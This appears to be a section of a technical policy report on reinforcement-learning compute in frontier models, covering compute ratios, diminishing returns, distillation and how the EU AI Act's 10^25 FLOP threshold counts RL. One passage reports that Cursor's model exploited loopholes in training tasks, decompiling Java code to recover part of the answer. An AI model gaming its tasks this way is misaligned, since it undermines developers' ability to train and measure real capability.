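Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot reports that it pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. For these, 6PD gives 3.0 × 10^24 and 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5.9 × 10^24 together. If Cursor's percentages are shares of FLOP, the totals follow:

| Model | Base | Cursor's training | Total |
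|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

On this estimate, the base model is below 10^25 FLOP and both Composer models are well above that level. If Cursor counted only Kimi K2's original pretraining as the base, their totals fall to 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, still above 10^25.

The unit is unclear because Cursor refers only to "compute". If it meant chip-hours, an estimate of operations needs two corrections in opposite directions. An hour of RL yields fewer operations than an hour of pretraining, but Cursor trained Composer 2 on NVIDIA's recent B300 chips in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which gives more operations per hour than older chips and 16-bit arithmetic. It isn't obvious which correction is larger.

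Cursor also keeps adding to its RL compute after release by training on real users' sessions. It uses signs that a user was pleased or annoyed as the reward, and says it ships an improved version several times a day this way. Cassano describes the method as inefficient and a finishing touch on a model that is already good, so it probably adds little compute for now.

Cursor announced that it was training its next model, a much larger one, from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* later put the figure at ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models and reported that SpaceX had acquired Cursor. Ten times the estimate for Composer 2.5 would be 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold. Neither source reports what share of the new model's compute is for RL.

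### Developers with low or unknown shares

Cursor and xAI are not typical. Kourabi and Patel estimate that when Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in 2025, Google had used less than 5% as much compute to post-train it as to pretrain it. They think Google raised the amount for Gemini 3 but stayed low compared with other leading developers. For Alibaba's Qwen models, they put post-training at around 5% of pretraining in January 2026. They describe most Chinese developers as still early in scaling RL. They don't explain either number, so both are closer to well-connected analysts' impressions than to measurements.

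The figures for two reasoning models with published training details are even lower. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, for 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives about 460 million tokens and, at 6P per token, 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Including generation, at 8P per token, would raise the total to 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Both totals are less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the RL of NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took less than 1% as much compute as the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B, the model NVIDIA started from.

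Both models nevertheless scored well on reasoning tests, because each developer had first fine-tuned its model on solutions from a stronger one. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. A low RL share may therefore only mean that another company had already done the RL. Nor can anyone infer a model's RL compute from its test scores.

Several Chinese developers describe how they trained their models without saying how much compute they used. Lambert lists the training stages, but not their compute shares, for two open models of early 2026. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with supervised fine-tuning and then with RL on text and images together, while Z.ai gave GLM-5 three successive rounds of RL, for reasoning, tool use and general behaviour. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, but calculating the compute would also require the number of attempts and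 their length. Cognition, a competitor of Cursor, also trained its SWE-1.5 coding model by RL on an open base, but did not name the base or give a compute ratio.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published an RL share for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest models of late 2026. The public evidence is therefore skewed toward companies that gained by reporting high ratios. xAI was advertising the size of its RL run, and Cursor was defending the originality of its model. Their ratios show that RL compute can exceed pretraining compute, but not what is normal among the leading developers.

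### Epoch AI's projection for 2026

In 2025 Epoch AI asked how long RL compute could keep growing as fast as it had from o1 to o3, when it rose tenfold in four months. That pace could not last, because the total compute of the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year, and once RL takes up most of a run, it can grow only as fast as the run itself. Epoch AI took DeepSeek-R1's RL, then estimated at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, as roughly the state of the art, and put the largest training runs at more than 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in seven to eleven months. Epoch AI concluded that RL compute and the total compute of the largest runs would probably converge by 2026.

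The starting estimate was too high. DeepSeek's later figures imply that R1-Zero's RL used at most about a tenth of that compute. But on this reasoning, needing one more tenfold increase delays the result by only three to five months, so the correction changes the projection little.

Developers' disclosures since then support a weaker conclusion. xAI and Cursor say their post-training compute has caught up with the compute used to pretrain the same model. The projection was about the largest training runs anywhere, which is a much higher bar. By the estimate above, Cursor used about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for its own training of Composer 2.5, a third of 10^26, and some of that was continued pretraining.

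Grok 4 is the best candidate for a model whose RL compute had reached the frontier by mid-2025, but whether it had depends on a utilisation figure that xAI has not published. Epoch AI put Grok 4's training cost at around $500 million. If half of that paid for RL, the RL budget was about $250 million. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining performed about 3 × 10^24 operations for $6 million, and at that rate $250 million buys 1.25 × 10^26 operations. If RL achieved only a third of the utilisation, the same money buys about 4 × 10^25. DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba were apparently still far from parity at the end of 2025.

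The predicted slowdown has some support. Cursor increased RL more than twentyfold between Composer 1 and 1.5, but increased its own training less than twofold between Composer 2 and 2.5. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because the second interval was half as long as the first and the later figure includes continued pretraining. Cursor also said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" when it announced its partnership with SpaceX.

 

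### Final runs and research compute

These ratios cover only the training of finished models, which accounts for a minority of developers' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs came to 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. They came to 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, both of which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

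The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of spending drops to about 12%. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

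A figure for RL's share of compute may count only the RL in the final training run, or it may also include RL experiments. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research compute, including $50 million on RL experiments and $10 million on a final run that is half RL. The company could truthfully say that RL took 55% of its research compute, although RL in the final run took only 5%. FundaAI's figure for OpenAI could include experiments in this way.

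The table lists the disclosures and estimates by date. "Unstated" means that the source refers to compute without giving a unit.

| Model | Date | Ratio | Unit | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Post-training 0.2% of pretraining | Chip-hours | Developer's report |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | RL under 1% of pretraining | FLOP | Estimate by Epoch AI from disclosed chip-hours |
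| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | RL under 0.01% of pretraining | FLOP | Estimate by Epoch AI from disclosed settings |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Post-training under 5% of pretraining | Unstated | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| o3 | April 2025 | Ten times o1, probably RL only | Unstated | Developer's chart |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | RL about equal to pretraining | Unstated | Developer's statement and chart |
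| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Post-training over 10% of pretraining | Cost | Developer's report |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | Post-training about 5% of pretraining | Unstated | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Post-training over 100% of pretraining | Unstated | Developer's launch post, reported by others |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Continued pretraining and RL about 75% of total | Unstated | Developer's statement, reported by eWeek |
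| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Continued pretraining and RL 85% of total | Unstated | Developer's product page |

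## How much capability reinforcement learning buys per unit of compute

Legal thresholds count a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pretraining, even though the two can add different amounts of capability. The first reasoning models improved so much with so little RL that matching those gains through pretraining would have taken many times as much compute. The gain per FLOP of RL has since fallen, and it varies widely with the base model, the task and the amount of RL already done.

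### The first gains were cheap

Researchers often express the value of a better training method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the method. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated this gain for OpenAI's o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. It then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would have matched the score of o1-high, the version of o1 set to reason at length. The estimate was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI took to be o1's starting point.

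Epoch AI thinks reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of the models it studied. If so, reasoning training that used less than 0.2 times a model's original compute replaced pretraining that would have used eight times that compute, a ratio of at least 40 to 1.

That ratio overstates the effect of training, because o1 also writes far more than GPT-4o before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it possible to separate the two effects, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI compared both settings with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the presumed starting model, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. These gains multiply, so an even split of a ninefold gain is threefold from each. Less than 0.2 units of training compute would then have replaced two units of pretraining, which is still a ratio of at least 10 to 1.

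The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 100 across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI had few models to fit, had to guess which base each reasoning model came from, and ignored improvements in pretraining methods over the same period. Mathematics improved most, while about a tenth of the benchmarks with scores for both reasoning and non-reasoning models showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph.

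Small teams have since improved open models substantially for little money. Together AI describes a run that used RL alone to turn Alibaba's Qwen3-32B into a coding agent, training on 4,500 tasks for six days with 64 H100 chips. That is about 9,200 chip-hours, or $18,000 at $2 an hour. According to Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, the model's release page, 200 training steps raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 20 percentage points. At 5% to 20% utilisation, the run used between 1.6 × 10^21 and 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an open 72-billion-parameter model rose from 11% to 39% on the same test after fine-tuning on its successful attempts and then RL.

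In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 200 steps. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, using at most 16,384 tokens per attempt. By the 8PT formula, the training took no more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The model's success rate on a single attempt at BoxNet, a puzzle outside the training data, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

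RL is even cheaper for small models. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that all post-training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 3,900 H800 GPU hours and cost less than $8,000, compared with $535,000 for the 456-billion-parameter MiniMax-M1.

Spending predicts results poorly, even among similar projects. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the estimated training costs of published RL models, which range from $42 to $103,000, alongside their scores on six mathematics tests. Two models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project cost $6,300 and $103,000, yet the cheaper one averaged 48.5% and the more expensive one 43.6%. They started from different base models, which affected their scores more than the difference in cost did.

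The gains from further training with little compute do have limits. OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study of its open-weight model gpt-oss found that even after fine-tuning for dangerous abilities, the model underperformed o3, a closed model already in use.

### Ten times the RL for three times the thinking

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, makes the best-known case for falling returns. It uses two charts from the launch of OpenAI's o1, which plot the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute and inference compute, both on a logarithmic axis. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's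 later chart for o3 fits this slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

The same slopes mean ten times as much RL training improves a model about as much as letting it reason three times as long. As a check, Ord compared o1 and o3 at different reasoning lengths. o3, which was trained with ten times as much RL, matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens.

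Scaling up RL was worthwhile while it used little compute relative to pretraining. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3's used 10%, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about 9%, and OpenAI avoided tripling the compute used for every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord drew on two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-3. Because RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same improvement would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Ord concluded that RL might deliver another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before it became too expensive.

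Ord also credits RL with less of the early gain than Epoch AI does. Even with thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the half of the gain that Epoch AI attributes to training includes some of the effect of longer reasoning. Ord instead compared the two models at equal output length. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, he attributed 6 percentage points of the improvement to RL and 28 to reasoning at up to thirty times the length. He attributed 9 points to RL and 15 to longer reasoning on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 points, respectively, on a practice version of AIME.

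The split is a better guide to where the costs of the improvement fall than to what caused it. Training is a one-off expense, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, which training thresholds don't count. But the earlier model could not have gained those 28 points just by writing more. Epoch AI notes that models such as the original GPT-4 improved little when users prompted them to think for longer. RL made the extra tokens useful, so some of the gain depends on both RL and longer reasoning. Ord accepts that RL made longer reasoning possible but argues that developers still have to pay for it.

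His numbers rest on narrow evidence. The slopes come from one company's charts of one kind of mathematics test, where answers are either right or wrong. One of the two conversions from inference to pretraining comes from an AI that played board games. These uncertainties compound over six orders of magnitude, so the million-fold figure is much less reliable than the tenfold comparison between o1 and o3.

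Overall progress has not slowed since Ord wrote. In 2025 the evaluator METR found that the length of software task a model could complete was doubling every seven months, and in November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Developers also improved their pretraining, tasks and methods and let models reason for longer, so this doesn't refute Ord, but it shows that poor returns to RL compute need not mean slow progress.

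### One bit per rollout

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord suggests that the poor returns may be due to how little information each RL token provides. Picking the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes about 16 bits of information. A partly trained model can already guess much of this, so he estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

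A pass/fail task provides at most one bit of information per rollout, however long the rollout is. It provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information. At a 10% success rate, the average is 0.47 bits. Ord thinks rollouts of 10,000 tokens were typical when OpenAI trained o1, and these would yield less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that a rollout needs a million tokens. It would still provide less than one bit, while pretraining would get about 3 million bits from the same amount of text.

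Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that they treat all bits as equally useful. Whether a repair worked is more useful information for a coding agent than the exact wording of an online comment. If capability depended only on the number of bits, RL could hardly have improved o1. Ord suspects that the shortage of bits makes the gains narrow, with models improving on the tasks they practise and much less on others.

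Low information per token doesn't by itself explain the flatter curve. If one method always needs a million times more compute than another, its curve on a logarithmic compute axis sits further to the right but has the same slope. For the slope to fall, the model must learn less per FLOP as the run goes on, which happens when rollouts get longer. R1-Zero's average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would be enough to halve the slope.

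A developer can counter this by getting more than one score from a rollout. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor identified individual turns where the model could have done better, such as a call to a tool that did not exist. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at that point, in this case a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for each next token. The training program then adjusted the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

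Every token in the corrected turn now provides a target, much as in pretraining, though this requires some extra processing. Cursor does not compare runs with and without the method, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute it saves. The company's examples are tool errors, coding style and communication, where a short hint can show the model what to do. It is less obvious what hint would help with a problem the model cannot solve.

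The other half of Ord's argument also applied to Composer 2.5. During RL, the model began to solve most of its training tasks and could learn little more from them, so Cursor selected and created harder ones throughout the run. Some of the new tasks had loopholes. In one, the model decompiled Java code to recover part of the answer, so compute meant to teach it programming was used to reinforce a workaround.

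### Curves with a ceiling

Ord had to read slopes from charts whose axes had few or no numbers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the curves directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours on NVIDIA GB200 chips. They trained models on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

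R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With B at 2, close to the value for their best method in one set of experiments, the formula gives:

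| RL compute | Share of the total gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One-third of M | 10% |
| M | 50% |
| Three times M | 90% |
| Ten times M | 99% |

Tripling compute from one-third of M adds 40% of the total gain, and tripling it again adds another 40%. Slightly more than tripling it a third time adds only 9%. The gain from an additional FLOP can therefore be large or close to zero at different points in a single run. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the second half. A developer with a stable method can therefore predict when the gains will level off.

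The ceiling depends on how the RL is done. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The base model also mattered a great deal. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth of the RL compute.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) separates choices that move the ceiling, such as better tasks and more reliable checking, from choices that only speed up the approach to it. The distinction is not always clear. The primer puts the design of the training objective mainly in the second group, but Khatri and colleagues found that changing the objective raised the ceiling in their basic setup and hardly moved it once they had fixed everything else. The curves are also less dependable on tasks other than those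 used in training. Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of such curves in predicting later performance varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

The same number of RL FLOP can be divided in different ways among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring. Wilhelm and Kao varied this division for models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with equal compute budgets. Larger models get fewer rollouts and updates from the same budget. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the heaviest updating usually gave the best final answers, but a model that judged the quality of the reasoning gave its highest ratings to a middle setting. The differences were small. The best accuracy for each type of reward was between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, a spread that chance could produce. The study is better evidence that a FLOP total leaves out important details than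 that any particular division is best.

#### Why pretraining changes the return on RL

All of these studies start from finished base models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied both pretraining and RL, in 36 combinations. This is far too expensive with large language models, so the researchers trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then practised puzzles with RL.

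Pretraining improved the results of RL in two ways. Models that were better at predicting human moves solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. Cursor's experiment with three amounts of continued pretraining suggests the same for code.

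The researchers used the chess results to calculate the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share rose from about 20% for budgets suited to a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for budgets suited to a 680-million-parameter model. With a small budget, more pretraining helped more than additional RL because RL was starting from too weak a model. These budgets were at least 10,000 times smaller than the EU's threshold, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models, though RL's results probably depend on pretraining there too.

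### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. In the usual test, a model attempts each problem k times, and its score, called pass@k, is the number of problems it solves at least once. The score measures how reliable the model is when k is 1, and gives an idea of which problems it can solve at all when k is in the hundreds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their own base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version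 did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that RL makes existing solutions more likely but can lose some rare ones.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

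Other experiments show RL going further. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for a family of logic puzzles, so that no solution could have been in the pretraining data. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after RL. Training with only pass/fail rewards had failed because the model never solved a puzzle and so never earned a reward. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to pass/fail. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and the measured return on RL compute would have been near zero. Then its success rate rose sharply.

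Longer training may matter as well. ProRL, a 2025 project that Khatri and colleagues describe, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows no trade-off between reliability and range, as the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose together throughout RL. This is the most relevant result for large commercial runs, though it comes from tests by the developer, Cursor. It contradicts Yue and colleagues only if the number of attempts was large, since their base models usually needed dozens of attempts or more to outperform the RL-trained versions.

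Cheng and colleagues found that RL reduced the number of problems models could solve on some tests and increased it for the same models on others. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the RL-trained models usually solved fewer problems than their base models, especially in mathematics. On the BoxNet puzzle, where the base model rarely succeeded, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. In experiments with easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

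So RL can add abilities if something produces the first successes for it to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model for this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve in a few hundred attempts, fine-tuned it on the stronger model's worked solutions and then ran RL. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

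For a regulator, the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable existing one matters less than it seems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and someone must then recognise the correct answer. If RL raises its success rate to 50%, five attempts are enough. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time finishes about 36% of such tasks, while one at 99% finishes 82%. Someone who needs the whole task done would see this improvement as a new ability, even if the model could already do every step.

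### Copying the gain by distillation

Distillation gave Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra high scores with hardly any RL of their own. DeepSeek had already compared distillation with RL when it released R1. It fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without any RL. It also ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on one of the base models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The RL version solved 47% of AIME 2024 problems, and the distilled version 72.6%.

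DeepSeek did not report the FLOP for this, but we can estimate it roughly. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on each three times, the 6PD formula gives about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. That is 3% to 13% of the RL compute for R1-Zero, as estimated from its chip-hours. Generating the examples would take only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and DeepSeek could use them for all six models.

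R1's original RL was inexpensive. Epoch AI cites an early estimate of about $1 million, more than three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for all of R1's additional training. Neither figure includes the cost of the base model, failed experiments or staff.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike the RL they tested, extended the range of problems a model could solve, because the teacher supplied reasoning the student would not have produced. This also explains why Cai and colleagues needed only a few worked solutions, since the teacher provided the first successes and RL then made them reliable.

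A newer case shows how little compute is needed when the teacher's answers already exist. *AgentMath* (2025) started from solutions written by an updated version of R1 and turned some of them into 20,000 examples of using code to solve mathematics problems. It then fine-tuned Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on these examples and ran 400 steps of RL. The whole process took 76 hours. The model scored 76.2% on AIME 2024, just above the 76.0% of Alibaba's own reasoning version. The first stage used 128 chips. If all 128 ran for the full 76 hours, the total was about 9,700 chip-hours, which would cost $19,000 at $2 an hour.

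Distillation transfers only part of a model's ability. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model lost ability in many other subjects but gained in a few, while Google's Gemma 3 got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. Distillation works best between closely related models, and mainly on the subjects in the examples. Within those limits, the fine-tuned model's own compute hardly reflects its ability, because most of the compute behind that ability is counted in another model's total.

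### What one FLOP of RL is worth

Ord's estimates imply a rough price for RL in terms of pretraining. If a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining, then six orders of magnitude of one equal two of the other. Near any given point, 1% more RL compute is worth about a third as much as 1% more pretraining compute. What that 1% costs depends on how much RL the developer has already done:

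| RL compute so far, relative to pretraining | Pretraining FLOP that one more RL FLOP replaces |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 300% | 0.11 |

The individual numbers are unreliable because they have all the weaknesses of the million-fold figure, but other evidence supports the general pattern. Epoch AI's estimates for the first reasoning models imply that each RL FLOP replaced at least 10 FLOP of pretraining, or at least 40 with longer thinking included. In the chess experiments, the best splits used 20% to 28% of total compute for RL, or 25% to 39% as much as for pretraining. At the best split, moving a FLOP from one stage to the other makes no difference, so a FLOP is worth the same in both. The close match with the table is probably a coincidence, because the models were so different. Still, both methods suggest that a FLOP of RL becomes worth less than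 a FLOP of pretraining well before the two stages use equal compute.

Some developers have gone far past that point, by their own figures, and they may have good reasons. Cursor wanted a coding agent, and practice in its own editor teaches skills that ordinary text does not contain. No amount of existing text would have helped with the puzzles Sun and colleagues invented, so the RL compute used on them has no pretraining equivalent. On some other benchmarks, RL gave reasoning models no improvement. A developer can also get more capability from further RL compute by improving the base model, finding better tasks or correcting a numerical error, and it can avoid using most of that compute by training its model to copy another model's answers.

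No single weight could therefore convert RL compute into equivalent pretraining compute for legal purposes. A weight of 33 might suit a model with very little RL, but by the same table it would overstate the value of further RL a hundredfold for a model like Grok 4, whose RL compute reportedly equalled its pretraining compute. A simple total that counts every FLOP equally undervalues RL by a factor of 33 in the first case and overvalues it by a factor of three in the second.

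## How the EU, US state and Korean thresholds count reinforcement learning

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this amount covers all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. People sometimes mistake the threshold for a limit on pretraining compute, which Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 but the Act does not contain.

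The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines leave little doubt that RL counts, although it is not among the examples. In the annex, the Commission tells developers to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. RL that makes a model more polite or cautious without making it more able also counts, because it changes the parameters.

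The Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. However, the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### An RL run under the EU guidelines

The annex mentions reward models but not RL or rollouts, so a developer has to fit each part of an RL run into more general categories. The update passes clearly count because they change the model's parameters, and they use about 6P FLOP for each token trained on.

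The compute used to generate rollouts also counts, because rollouts are synthetic data. When a model trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, the guidelines count the forward passes that generated the data, including any that was discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning covers the attempts that Meta's program skips because all eight earned the same reward, and the surplus rollouts in the *ROSE* experiment.

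The guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer that published its rollouts could try to use this exclusion to avoid counting the generation passes, which make up a quarter of the compute in a simple run. The argument looks weak, because a developer can easily identify text that its own model has just written, but the wording does not rule it out.

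The guidelines exclude compute used "to train auxiliary model(s) such as value functions or reward models". This exclusion covers training a value function, which is the critic in older RL methods, and training a model that predicts which answers people prefer. It does not mention running a finished reward model to score rollouts. The general rule suggests that scoring counts, because the scores determine how the parameters change. The same goes for the forward passes of a frozen reference model. Either could use a significant amount of compute.

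Evaluations do not count if they are purely diagnostic. If a developer also uses a test to choose which tasks the model practises next, as when Cursor selected harder tasks during its RL run, the test is harder to call purely diagnostic. Failed experiments do not count if they improve the model only through what the researchers learn from them. If a developer abandons a trial run but fine-tunes the final model on its successful rollouts, the compute used to generate those rollouts counts.

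The guidelines also exclude the recomputation of intermediate results. Training software commonly saves memory by deleting these results during the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. The forward pass that RL software repeats after generation is a different computation. The guidelines' formula treats one forward and one backward pass together as a "full pass", so the whole 6P remains in the count.

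| Part of the RL run | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Parameter updates | Yes |
| Generating private rollouts, including discarded ones | Yes |
| Processing tool outputs during a rollout | Yes, as part of generation |
| Running a reward model or reference model | Probably, under the general rule |
| Training a reward model or critic | No |
| Purely diagnostic evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
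| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |

A hypothetical example shows how much the uncertain items can matter. A developer pretrains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 23 trillion tokens, which takes 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. During RL, the model generates 20 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on half of them. A reward model with 20 billion active parameters scores all the rollouts, and a reference model the same size as the main model processes the half used for training.

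| Item | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| Parameter updates | 2.4 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Generation | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Scoring by the reward model | 0.8 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| Reference model | 0.8 × 10^24 | 1.11 × 10^25 |

The items that clearly count leave the model 5% below the threshold. Adding either of the two that only probably count takes it over.

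The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so generating rollouts in 4-bit arithmetic saves money and time but does not lower the FLOP count.

#### Distilled and merged specialists

The exclusion for distillation could remove far more RL compute than any other exclusion. It covers the compute used to train a parent model, even where the parent, in the guidelines' words, "coincides with the concerned model". On a plain reading, the RL that produced DeepSeek-V4's specialist copies does not count towards the final model's total. Pretraining the shared base, training by distillation and generating any private data for the distillation do count.

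If DeepSeek had averaged the specialists' parameters instead, the guidelines would include all the compute used to train the specialists, as they do for any model made by merging weights. Two developers could therefore run the same RL on the same specialists and report different totals if one distilled them and the other merged them.

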